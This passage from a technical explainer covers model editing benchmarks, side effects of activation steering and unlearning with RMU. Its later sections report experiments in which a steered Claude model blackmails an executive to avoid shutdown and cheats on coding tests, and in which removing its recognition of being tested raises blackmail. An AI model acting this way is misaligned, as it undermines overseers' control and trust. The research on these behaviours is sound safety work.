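| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test for off-target effects, and the other four criteria test for required consequences. In composition I, the model has to recall a fact about the new sibling. In composition II, it has to identify Prince from the record label before it can use the edit.

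The team drew its facts from Wikidata, a public database. For each of 54 relations, such as "sibling" or "capital", they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. They used the listed relations for questions whose answers should change and unlisted ones for questions whose answers should stay the same. According to the abstract, the benchmark has 5,000 edits, but the subsets described in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 questions on average.

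Two of their precautions are worth copying. They scored only edits that had worked on the edited question itself. They also kept only questions that the model could answer before the edit, so that they didn't mistake its existing errors for damage from the edit.

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets. MEND, an older method, trains a second network to turn an example into a change to the model's weights.

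| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition I | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition II | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Relation specificity tests cover facts about the same subject that the model got right before the edit and that the edit was not meant to change. The low scores on these tests are what one would expect if the edit applies in full to every question about the subject. Results were generally poor except on aliases, where at least 86.8 per cent of answers were correct in every setting.

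Later papers disagree about which consequences of an edit are hardest to obtain. *ChainEdit* (2025) ranks logical generalisation as the hardest, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) ranks two-step questions as the hardest. The table supports both, since ROME and MEMIT did worst on logical generalisation and MEND did worst on two-step questions.

After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 53.8 per cent of logical generalisation questions correctly for random subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones, possibly because more facts depend on a popular subject.

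Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent of them and avoided answering in 45 per cent, with phrases such as "a mystery". In the rest, it gave a wrong object or unrelated text.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

The best scores came from a baseline that changes no weights and instead puts a sentence of the form "Imagine that Carminowe would have been Prince's sibling" before the question. With this baseline, LLaMA averaged 82.5 per cent on the random facts, compared with 48.7 per cent with ROME, and its score on relation specificity rose from 38.9 to 69.6 per cent. GPT-3, whose weights were not public, averaged between 78 and 90 per cent with the fact in the prompt.

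Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. The sentence names both people, and attention heads can retrieve either name when a later step needs it, whichever person the question asks about. ROME writes an entry in one layer, and that entry responds only to keys similar to the one for Prince. Giving the fact in a sentence also leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't alter other lookups.

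The comparison makes prompting look somewhat better than it is. The set of successful edits differs between methods, so the methods were not tested on exactly the same questions, and prompting requires someone to supply a sentence stating the new fact every time. Even with the fact in its prompt, GPT-3 answered only 31 to 69 per cent of the logical generalisation questions correctly, depending on the subset. In a sample of 100 such questions, it avoided answering 49.

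### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested chains of up to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately, and they counted the model as correct if it answered any of three phrasings of the question correctly.

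Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After edits with ROME, it recalled 88.3 per cent of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4 per cent of the questions that depended on them. MEMIT inserted more of the facts but did no better on the questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning step by step, the score with ROME rose to 19.9 per cent, about half the unedited model's score.

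Writing out the steps probably helps because it puts the edited subject into the text. ROME stores its new entry under the key computed at the last token of a name, but the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions "Prince". The model may still work out that Prince is meant, but if it does so at another token or in a layer after the edited one, it doesn't retrieve the new entry. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) builds its test around this distinction, using 240 questions in which the edited fact is the first step and 359 in which it is the second, with edits at different layers. Anyone checking an edit should include both kinds of question.

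Zhong and colleagues also built a system, MeLLo, that keeps the edits in a separate store. The model splits a question into steps and compares each provisional answer with the store before moving to the next step. MeLLo did much better than the weight edits, which is consistent with the prompt's success in RippleEdits.

Older results for systems of this kind need careful interpretation. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that 998 of the 3,000 questions in the commonly used set had expected answers that became wrong once the edits for other questions were also applied. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. The 7.4 per cent figure is unaffected because it comes from applying the edits for one question at a time.

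### Why the same edit fails in both directions

ROME spreads an edit to other keys according to how similar they are to the edited key, but this similarity has no fixed connection with which facts logically depend on the edit. The key for Nicholas Carminowe may be perpendicular to the key for Prince and so receive none of the edit, although the model's answer about Carminowe's siblings should change. The key for another musician may have a cosine of 0.3 with Prince's and receive 30 per cent of the edit, although nothing about that musician should change. A stronger edit increases the unwanted change for the musician and still has no effect on Carminowe.

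The model can answer wrongly even when a question does reach the new entry. The optimiser chose v₀ to make the model output the new answer to one prompt. Later computations use the direction that normally represents "tennis", and v₀ may contain little of it. In that case the model answers "tennis" when asked about Jordan's sport, but doesn't answer "racket" when asked what equipment he plays with. This explanation fits the poor scores on composition I, though none of the studies above tested it directly.

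### Damage that follows no logical link

Checks derived from rules about siblings or capitals will miss changes to unrelated facts. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) address this in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* with Graphical Impact Evaluation (GIE), which selects facts that the unedited model represents similarly to the edited fact, whether or not the two are related. It then measures how the edit changes the model's perplexity on those facts. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so a rise means that the model assigns a sentence a lower probability.

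On GPT-2 XL, the only model they tested, distance in a database of facts did not consistently predict the damage. Facts several links away from the edit, or with no link to it, sometimes suffered as much as close ones. GIE detected 90 per cent of the overall effect at a tenth of the cost of the more obvious approach, which tests the edited fact's neighbours in the database. (Another way of choosing such facts compares their gradients, as *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) does.)

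Wang and colleagues use "ripple effect" only for unwanted changes, which they say an editing method should aim to eliminate completely, whereas Cohen and colleagues use it for the further changes that an edit requires. If a fact should change because of the edit, a perfect edit lowers the probability the model gives to the sentence stating the old fact, and GIE counts this as damage. GIE is therefore useful only for facts that the editor has already decided should stay the same.

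### What repeated edits do

A single edit rarely ruins a model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one ROME edit raised perplexity by about 1 on the facts most similar to the edited one. After 50 edits to randomly chosen facts, perplexity had risen by about 980 on the most similar facts and about 995 on facts unlike any of those edited. By then the model was producing repetitive nonsense, and the damage no longer depended on similarity. MEMIT changed perplexity by at most 2 points even after 200 edits.

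The spill formula suggests that small disturbances can build up over many edits. Suppose each of 1,000 equal-sized edits sends 5 per cent of its change to the same bystander. The total is about 0.05 × √1000, or 1.6 times the size of one edit, if the changes point in unrelated directions, and 50 times if they all point the same way. ROME also estimates C only once, from ordinary text, so it doesn't specially protect facts inserted by earlier edits.

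*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes both kinds of loss. The researchers made up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, one at a time, and the score on neighbouring facts fell continuously. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did. With ROME, insertion kept working perfectly until the model collapsed, so testing only the latest edit gives no warning. A single edit could disable the model, though MEMIT was more robust to this.

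In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues found that ROME began to deteriorate at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits, the similarity between GPT-J's text about a subject and a reference text had fallen from 29.4 to 3.3. With fine-tuning, a score that drops when text becomes repetitive fell from 622 to 294, although the model still gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 99.4 per cent of cases. Some early figures for ROME may be too pessimistic because its original code handled keys inconsistently. Later researchers switched to a corrected version.

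### Tests closer to real use

Most of these scores date from 2022 to 2024 and are for models that were small even then. More recent work has mostly made the scores look worse.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editing methods to correct questions that Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b got wrong, then let the edited models answer freely. On Llama-2, the methods corrected 38.5 per cent of the errors on average, whereas earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96 per cent. ROME corrected 58.5 per cent on Llama-2 and 69.1 per cent on Llama-3.

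Most of the difference came from the way the earlier tests worked. They used teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each further token. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything false the model would have written after that point. This mattered most for GRACE and WISE, two recent methods that had looked nearly perfect. In free generation, GRACE corrected about 1 per cent of Llama-2's errors. Even with teacher forcing, putting task instructions before the question lowered its score on Llama-3 from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent.

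Yang and colleagues also applied edits one after another, as someone maintaining a real system would. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate was about 10 per cent. Single edits had only minor side effects on unrelated facts by the usual measure.

That measure is itself doubtful. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined 2,000 questions from zsRE, the standard set for checking that unrelated knowledge stays intact. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B's answers matched the expected ones for only about a third of them. The usual token-by-token score was 40.6 per cent for the questions the model could answer and 37.6 per cent for those it couldn't, so it hardly reflects knowledge. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", almost any model will continue with "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was.

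The neighbourhood score in CounterFact has the opposite weakness, because it measures only whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one. If changing Jordan's sport to tennis makes the model uncertain about LeBron James's sport but leaves basketball more probable than tennis, the score does not change.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit, instead of checking them against expected answers. The tester records the probabilities of all possible next tokens at the end of the question both times and measures how far they have moved. This method works for any question, detects small shifts, and responds better when an editor strengthens the protection of old facts. It doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so it too requires deciding beforehand what should stay the same.

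The largest model whose weights were edited in the studies above had 20 billion parameters. Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled the consequences of a ROME edit better, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But these percentages may not hold for current models.

### Which consequences are the right ones?

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is often unclear which other answers should change after an edit. Suppose an editor teaches a model that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else, and the edit does not settle which. Similarly, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street does not settle where he lives instead. The problem is worse for stranger edits. If the moon were made of cheese, much of the history of the solar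 system would have to be different, and nobody can say how.

What follows from an edited fact also depends on the model's other beliefs, which researchers rarely check. Philosophers have worked for decades on how to revise beliefs rationally without agreeing on a method. An edit also comes without a source or context, so it is unclear whether the model should treat "The Space Needle is in London" as news, fiction or somebody's mistake.

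The benchmarks contain examples of the problem. One item in *MQuAKE* makes James Watt the creator of the film WALL-E and moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model is then expected to answer that the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in Beijing. But someone who learned that Watt had created WALL-E might well conclude that he worked for Pixar, and would be marked wrong. In RippleEdits, adding Carminowe as Prince's sibling should leave Prince's mother the same. Yet under one of Cohen and colleagues' rules for the sibling relation, siblings have the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. Either answer is defensible, and so is the answer that they are half-brothers.

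One reply is to test real changes, whose consequences can be checked against what happened. *MQuAKE* has 1,868 questions based on differences between Wikidata in 2021 and in 2023, and half of the listed edits in RippleEdits are recent facts. Hase and colleagues also see promise in this approach, but doubt that new facts are representative of the old misunderstandings people will want to correct. The range is also narrow, since *MQuAKE* found only six relations whose changes mostly reflected real events.

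Evaluators can also test only consequences that hardly anyone would dispute, such as those that follow from Prince and Prince Roger Nelson being the same man, or from siblinghood being symmetric. The objection doesn't justify failures on these, and ROME's low scores for logical generalisation include many of them.

Hase and colleagues addressed this problem by building a small world in which every consequence has an exact probability. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of artificial text about 100,000 facts. In this world, where a person was educated makes some occupations more likely than others. A Bayesian model of the same text gives the probability each occupation should have after the person's place of education is edited. They edited the language model by fine-tuning it with a rank-one update, which works about as well as ROME.

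The model learned the edited facts perfectly, and its accuracy on other subjects barely changed. When an edit should have changed the most likely occupation, the model was right 1 per cent of the time. It would also accept an edited statement without accepting a sentence saying that the statement was true. The authors suggest that because training on a fixed body of text never requires a model to revise its beliefs, there may be no revision mechanism for a few more training steps to trigger.

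This removes the doubt about what the right answers are, but it makes the test less realistic. The model was tiny and never properly learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and the researchers accept that a larger one might do better. They also had to choose which Bayesian model to treat as rational. Still, the edits missed nearly every consequence even though the right answers were not in dispute, so badly chosen answers are unlikely to be the only cause of the failures in the other benchmarks.

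As a practical check, the editor can list before the edit which answers must change, which must stay the same and which are open. The open answers should not count for or against the edit, but they are still worth recording because a user may ask those questions.

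## Steering a behaviour and measuring what else moves

Someone who edits a fact can list which other answers should change, but this is harder to do for a behaviour. If a model is steered to flatter its users less, for example, it is hard to say in advance whether it should also become blunter or refuse more requests. Anyone who steers a behaviour therefore has to measure many others. How many of them change depends partly on how the steering vector was made.

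### From examples to a vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to flatter its users less. For the usual recipe, the developer records activations, often at the last token, on texts in which the assistant flatters the user and on texts in which it gives an honest opinion. If μ⁺ is the average over the flattering texts and μ⁻ the average over the honest ones, the direction is

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

which the developer usually scales to length 1. Subtracting some multiple of d from the stream should then reduce flattery.

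Anything else that differs on average between the two sets also ends up in d. Suppose the flattering texts contain on average 3 more units of flattery and 1 more unit of politeness, and the two directions are perpendicular. Scaled to length 1, d is 0.95 flattery and 0.32 politeness, so adding any multiple of d changes politeness a third as much as flattery. The two sets should therefore differ in the target behaviour and as little else as possible.

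Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tried to remove such differences when they made vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all emotions to remove what the stories had in common. They then projected out the directions that accounted for half the variation in activations on emotionally neutral texts. They expect some accidental differences to remain.

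Other methods use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the recorded vectors vary most. That direction represents flattery only if flattery is the largest difference among the texts. If half the texts are about cooking and half are about law, it may mostly separate those two topics.

### Choices that affect the spread

The developer can add the direction or project it out. By the first-order rule, adding a times d moves a reader r by a (r · d) on every text. Projecting out removes whatever amount of d the stream contains:

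h′ = h − (h · d) d

Projecting out d moves the reader by −(h · d)(r · d), which depends on the text. For a reader with r · d = 0.3, adding d with a = −4 causes a shift of −1.2 on every text. Projection causes a shift of −1.5 on a text with 5 units of flattery and −0.06 on a text with 0.2 units. Projection therefore has little effect on texts where the concept is absent, but it can do more damage where the concept is present for another reason, such as when a user asks whether a character in a novel is being insincere.

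The neutral amount along d is not always zero, though. If honest texts average 2 units along d, projecting out d shifts even those texts by −2 on average. A variant of the method adds (μ⁻ · d) d after the projection, which sets every text's component along d to the average of the honest examples.

The layer matters because a change at an early layer affects more of the computations that follow, though it also leaves more layers that can undo it. A late change may come after the model has already used the concept. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) searched layers between 25 and 80 per cent of the way through each model and found that the best layer usually differed between methods. A layer that worked in one paper is therefore not a safe default for another model or behaviour.

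The developer also chooses which token positions to steer. Steering at every token changes how the model processes the user's message as well as how it answers, while steering only after the message leaves the activations at the message unchanged. Siu and colleagues suggest that steering only after the message should reduce the side effects and also weaken the effect on the target behaviour. They did not test the choice of positions separately from the other differences between methods.

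Steering strength has no common unit. Siu and colleagues multiply a vector of length 1 by whole numbers from −3 to 3, while Sofroniew and colleagues give strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length, so 0.05 means 5 per cent of that length. Because the stream's length varies between layers and models, a multiplier of 3 may change the stream slightly in one layer or model and drastically in another.

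Picking the setting with the best score on the target does nothing to limit side effects. Siu and colleagues therefore discard any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities on everyday instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1 (zero means no change). Without this filter, steering was more effective for some targets, but its side effects often more than doubled.

### What to measure

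It would be convenient to predict the side effects from the overlap between vectors, but *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that similarity alone predicts them poorly. The alternative is to steer the model and run a fixed set of tests before and after. For the vector that reduces flattery, a reasonable set would be:

| What to measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Flattery on new prompts, including kinds absent from the examples |
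| General ability | Knowledge questions, mathematics and the fluency of ordinary text |
| Closely related behaviours | Praise for work that deserves it, and sympathy for a grieving user |
| Safety behaviours | Refusal of harmful requests, and honesty about uncertainty |
| Control | All the same tests with random vectors of equal size |

Even for the target behaviour, the average effect is not enough to evaluate a steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes earlier work in which accidental features of the examples contributed substantially to the effect on individual inputs, and the vector had the opposite of the intended effect for some concepts. A vector can thus reduce flattery on average but increase it for a particular group of users.

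The random vectors show how much change any disturbance of that size would cause. If mathematics scores fall by 6 points with the flattery vector and by 5 with random ones, the fall is little evidence of a connection between flattery and mathematics, although users will still notice the fall. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single vector may happen to overlap with something important.

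When the developer projects out a random direction as a control, it overlaps so little with the stream that removing it changes almost nothing, and nearly any real concept will look influential by comparison. The random change should therefore be as large as the change the real intervention makes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments suggest that models may also damp random pushes more strongly than pushes along concepts, so a vector for an unrelated concept is a useful second control. If the intervention adds a vector, the developer can also try subtracting it. If adding and subtracting the vector move a behaviour in opposite directions, general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

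With a hundred separate measurements, about five will pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. Siu and colleagues correct for this, and anyone running a long list of checks should do the same.

### How an average can hide a side effect

Suppose steering lowers a model's score on one of ten behaviours by 30 points and leaves the other nine unchanged. The average falls by 3 points, which looks harmless. If another behaviour improves by 30 points, the average doesn't change. Siu and colleagues avoid this cancellation by squaring the changes, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives 9.5 points in the first case and 13.4 in the second. The result doesn't show which behaviour changed or whether it got better, so readers still need the separate scores.

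A score for a single behaviour can hide a side effect too. Suppose a model completes sentences about social groups, and 40 per cent of its completions are stereotyped, 40 per cent are stereotype-free and 20 per cent are irrelevant. One steering vector reduces the stereotyped completions to 25 per cent. Another leaves them at 40 per cent and reduces the irrelevant ones to 5 per cent. Both raise the stereotype-free share to 55 per cent, so a test that records only this share scores them equally, even though only the first reduces stereotyping.

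*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes a similar problem in real models. In pretrained models, steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the aggregate scores did not show the difference. The paper hypothesises that fine-tuning concentrates the activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. A developer who has tested a vector on a pretrained model should repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

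### Side effects across nine areas of safety

*SteeringSafety* is a benchmark with 18 datasets in nine areas. Siu and colleagues steered five of the behaviours it covers: refusal of harmful requests, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, and implicit and explicit social bias. Intrinsic hallucination means contradicting or going beyond a text in the prompt, while extrinsic hallucination means making claims that nothing supports. Implicit bias means relying on stereotypes to answer questions, and explicit bias means agreeing with toxic statements about a group.

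In the main experiments, they measured the other four areas without steering them. "Social behaviours" covers sycophancy, favouring particular brands, posing as human and prolonging conversations needlessly. "Epistemic integrity" covers common misconceptions and whether the model distorts an opinion when rephrasing it. The last two are reasoning and "normative judgement", which covers everyday moral questions and political views.

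The team used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested five steering methods, three that take the difference between two averages and two that use principal components. They tried to improve the models' behaviour on hallucination and bias, but for refusal they tried to make the models refuse less, to test how well their safety training holds up.

The table shows the typical size of the side effects in percentage points, calculated from squares as above. It leaves out political views, for which neither direction counts as an improvement.

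| Area affected | Suppressing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Of the 990 changes behind these figures, 515 were for the worse, 343 were for the better and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, and made up 84 per cent of the sum of squared changes. The one exception was that suppressing refusals mostly improved epistemic integrity.

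These averages probably understate the side effects of steering that works, because they include several methods that hardly changed the model's refusals and had only small side effects. In the worst cases, social behaviours deteriorated by 76 per cent and moral judgement by 26 per cent.

Across the models, social behaviours and normative judgement suffered most, and reasoning barely changed. Reasoning benchmarks, which developers often use to check for damage, are therefore poor at detecting the most likely side effects of steering. Suppressing refusals affected social behaviours most in all three sizes of Qwen tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In a further test on long documents, no difference exceeded 6.1 points.

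Other effects depended on the model. Suppressing refusals severely damaged Llama's moral judgement but hardly affected Qwen's. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the models, hallucination steering produced shifts ranging from 25 per cent to the right to 28 per cent to the left, two extremes that would nearly cancel out if averaged.

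The side effects also depended on the steering method. Two methods reduced extrinsic hallucination in Llama, but one also reduced intrinsic hallucination while the other increased it. In an additional experiment, steering the models towards better moral judgement raised Llama's score by up to 21.2 per cent, but with two of the methods it also increased both kinds of bias, which would be hard to predict from what "moral judgement" and "bias" mean.

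Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the cause, since directions that overlap by accident would overlap differently in each model, but they say they have not tested this. They compare the steered model with the unsteered one, so their measurements do not show how much a random push of the same size would have changed. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the social behaviours from about 110 short answers each, and it agreed only moderately well with human judges. The team advises reading these scores as trends.

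### Related behaviours and unfamiliar inputs

A broad benchmark may miss changes in the behaviours closest to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026) focus on these in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They define "specificity" as the degree to which steering changes only what it should, and they test it at three levels. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same. Control specificity means that a closely related behaviour stays the same. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same on inputs unlike those used to make the steering vector.

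The study applied five steering methods to four models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, the aim was to stop the models refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for instructions on making a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour was refusing requests that are actually harmful.

Most methods reduced refusals of harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B originally answered 68 per cent of the harmless requests in one test set, and practically all of them with the best method. General ability hardly changed, with one exception. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a vector optimised directly on example answers reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 62 to 33 per cent and on mathematics problems from 19 to 2 per cent. The same vector slightly improved the model's safety score on harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals would have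 missed the damage.

The safety score on plainly harmful requests also fell by at most 10 points with the other methods. But on less familiar inputs, steering for this harmless aim weakened refusals in all four models, even though examples of correct refusals were used to make the vectors.

The other set of tests steered models to follow a text supplied with a question when the text contradicted what they had learned in training. This worked, and the models could still answer from memory when there was no text. But when the text was irrelevant or misleading, the steered models took their answers from it more often than they did without steering. The vectors came from examples that contrasted following a text with ignoring it, and none of those texts were irrelevant. Steering may have made the models more likely to follow any text, which would fit the examples equally well.

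The vectors with the greatest effect on the target often did the most damage on unfamiliar inputs. Goyal and Daumé conclude that a developer needs all three levels of testing, because a harmful vector can look safe in the first two. They did not test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### One direction and several behaviours

Sofroniew and colleagues found that a single emotion vector in a much larger model could change largely unrelated behaviours. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along its vector for "desperate", which came from stories about desperate characters. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone who was about to shut it down, adding the vector at a strength of 0.05 led to blackmail in 72 per cent of runs. Subtracting it reduced the rate to zero.

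They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could report this or cheat, for instance by writing the expected results into the program. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted the vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 per cent when they added it. Adding it also made the model harsher with users who held implausible beliefs.

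Reversing the sign of the steering vector reversed its effects on blackmail and cheating, so general disruption can't explain them. We would expect these effects if many computations use the same representation of desperation, but the experiments don't rule out that the vector overlaps with several separate directions.

Adding the vector for "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating, but it also made the model more sycophantic, as did adding the vectors for "happy" and "loving". When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" added at a strength of 0.1 it encouraged the belief. Subtracting these vectors made the model less sycophantic but harsher, and a developer who measured only sycophancy would miss the harshness.

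Steering with the "angry" vector made blackmail more frequent up to a strength of about 0.025 and less frequent beyond that. In one transcript at a strength of 0.1, the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten him with. A test that counts only blackmail would record this as better behaviour.

The model's output may not reveal why its behaviour changed. When steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat on a programming task, its text showed no clear sign of desperation.

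### Removing the recognition of a test

Gurnee and colleagues used a blackmail scenario for a different purpose in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In it, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to decommission the model that day is having an affair. The model often remarks in its reasoning that the situation must be a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens readout early in the prompt, before the model writes anything.

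To test whether this recognition was part of why the model behaved well, the team collected 28 tokens that stood for it, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the readouts of six versions of the scenario. They then ablated the corresponding J-lens vectors at every token position throughout the workspace layers, and ran each version 30 times with the ablation and 30 times without.

The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Without the ablation, it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. With the ablation, it did so in 13 of 180. If the ablation made no difference and the runs were independent, the probability of all 13 attempts falling in the ablated half would be about 1 in 10,000. (As there were only six prompts, the rate of 7 per cent may not carry over to other scenarios.)

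Whether the blackmail is a side effect depends on the purpose of the intervention. It would be a serious off-target effect for a developer who only wanted the model to stop commenting on tests. An evaluator who wants to know how the model acts when it believes the situation is real would regard it as a required consequence, because a model that no longer recognises a test should behave as it would outside one.

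Gurnee and colleagues favour the evaluator's reading, concluding that the J-lens vectors carried the recognition and that this recognition was one cause of the model's good behaviour. There were other causes, since the model still declined to blackmail in 167 of the 180 ablated runs, mostly on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The conclusion depends on the ablation having removed the model's recognition of tests and little else. The fall from 71 to 3 per cent is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because J-lens vectors are defined by the words they make a model say. Ablating the vectors for "fake" and "scenario" should therefore make the model mention tests less often, even if it still recognises tests in some other way.

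Other computations may also use the ablated directions. The concept of something fake is relevant to deceit as well as to tests, and a model might be more likely to blackmail because it represents deceit less well. The team compared the ablated model with the intact one. Ablating 28 equally active vectors for unrelated words would show how much of the change comes from general disruption. It would also help to *strengthen* the model's recognition of a test in a scenario where it sometimes attempts blackmail without intervention, as it does in Sofroniew and colleagues' version. If this recognition restrains the model, it should attempt blackmail less often.

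The transcripts support the team's reading. Without the ablation, the model typically starts its reasoning by identifying the situation as a test of its ethics. With the ablation, it reasons coherently about a shutdown it treats as real, and in a few runs it concludes that blackmail is its only option. General damage would more likely have produced confused text. It is most likely that the directions represented the model's recognition of the test and that this recognition restrained it, but how much of the 7 per cent is due to this remains uncertain.

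The 180 runs without blackmail are statistically compatible with a true blackmail rate of up to about 1.7 per cent, but that limit applies only to situations that the model is equally likely to recognise as a test.

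## Removing knowledge and measuring the damage to what remains

Steering can't permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so a developer who wants to remove it has to change the weights. The change should affect the model's answers to every question that requires the knowledge and to no others. This is especially hard in biology, where someone developing a vaccine and someone planning an attack need many of the same facts.

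### Two ways to make a model forget

A model's loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Ordinary training lowers this loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, and developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set:

L = loss(retain set) − λ × loss(forget set)

The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the model to forget. Because −log p has no upper limit, the optimiser can always lower L by making the forget texts less probable, long after the model has stopped producing them. A weighted version therefore multiplies each token's loss by p^α, so that tokens that already have a low probability count for less. With α = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.93, and one with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 0.50.

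This loss doesn't specify which weights should change, so the optimiser changes whichever ones the forget texts use. Suppose the model's prediction for a text is w · x, where the vector x represents the text and w is a list of weights. Gradient ascent on a forget text x_f adds a multiple a of x_f to w, so the prediction for any other text x changes by a (x_f · x). This is the first-order rule again, except that the weights change instead of the stream. The more a harmless text's vector overlaps with x_f, the more its prediction changes. Training on the retain set counteracts this, but only along directions that the retain texts' vectors span.

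Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, changes the activations at one layer instead of the output. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced a set of multiple-choice questions, WMDP, as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone make biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Let h(x) be the activation at the chosen layer, h₀(x) the activation there in the original model, and u a fixed random direction of length 1. RMU minimises

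L = average of |h(x) − c u|² over the forget set + α × average of |h(x) − h₀(x)|² over the retain set

The first term pushes the activations on forget texts towards one long, meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values. (This α is unrelated to the one above.) The team trained only the MLPs in the chosen layer and the two layers before it. For the model Yi-34B, they chose layer 15 and set c to 300.

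An earlier version of the method pushed the activations from "expert" towards "novice". The team then found that making the activations longer in any direction caused the forgetting, so they switched to a random direction. This fits the effect of normalisation at high steering strengths.

RMU affects shared structure in two ways. Every layer after the chosen one reads the altered stream, so on a forget text all later computations lose their usual input, whatever task they serve. The retrained MLPs also have to detect a forget text by its features, and a harmless text about viruses has many of the same features. In the team's experiments, the loss did little to train the MLPs to distinguish the two, because the retain set consisted of general Wikipedia articles. The team had also collected retain texts about biology and computing, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly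 different from the forget set, since similar texts risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget.

### What a forget set and a broad exam miss

Developers often test unlearning with both questions about the removed topic and a broad exam such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table gives Yi-34B's percentage accuracy before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25%.

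| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| MMLU, college biology | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| MMLU, college computer science | 63.0 | 57.0 |
| MMLU, virology | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 84.0 | 46.0 |

The model now does no better than guessing on ordinary virology questions, even though the first three rows suggest that it lost the dangerous knowledge and kept nearly everything else. If all 57 subjects counted equally, the 35-point drop in virology would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points.

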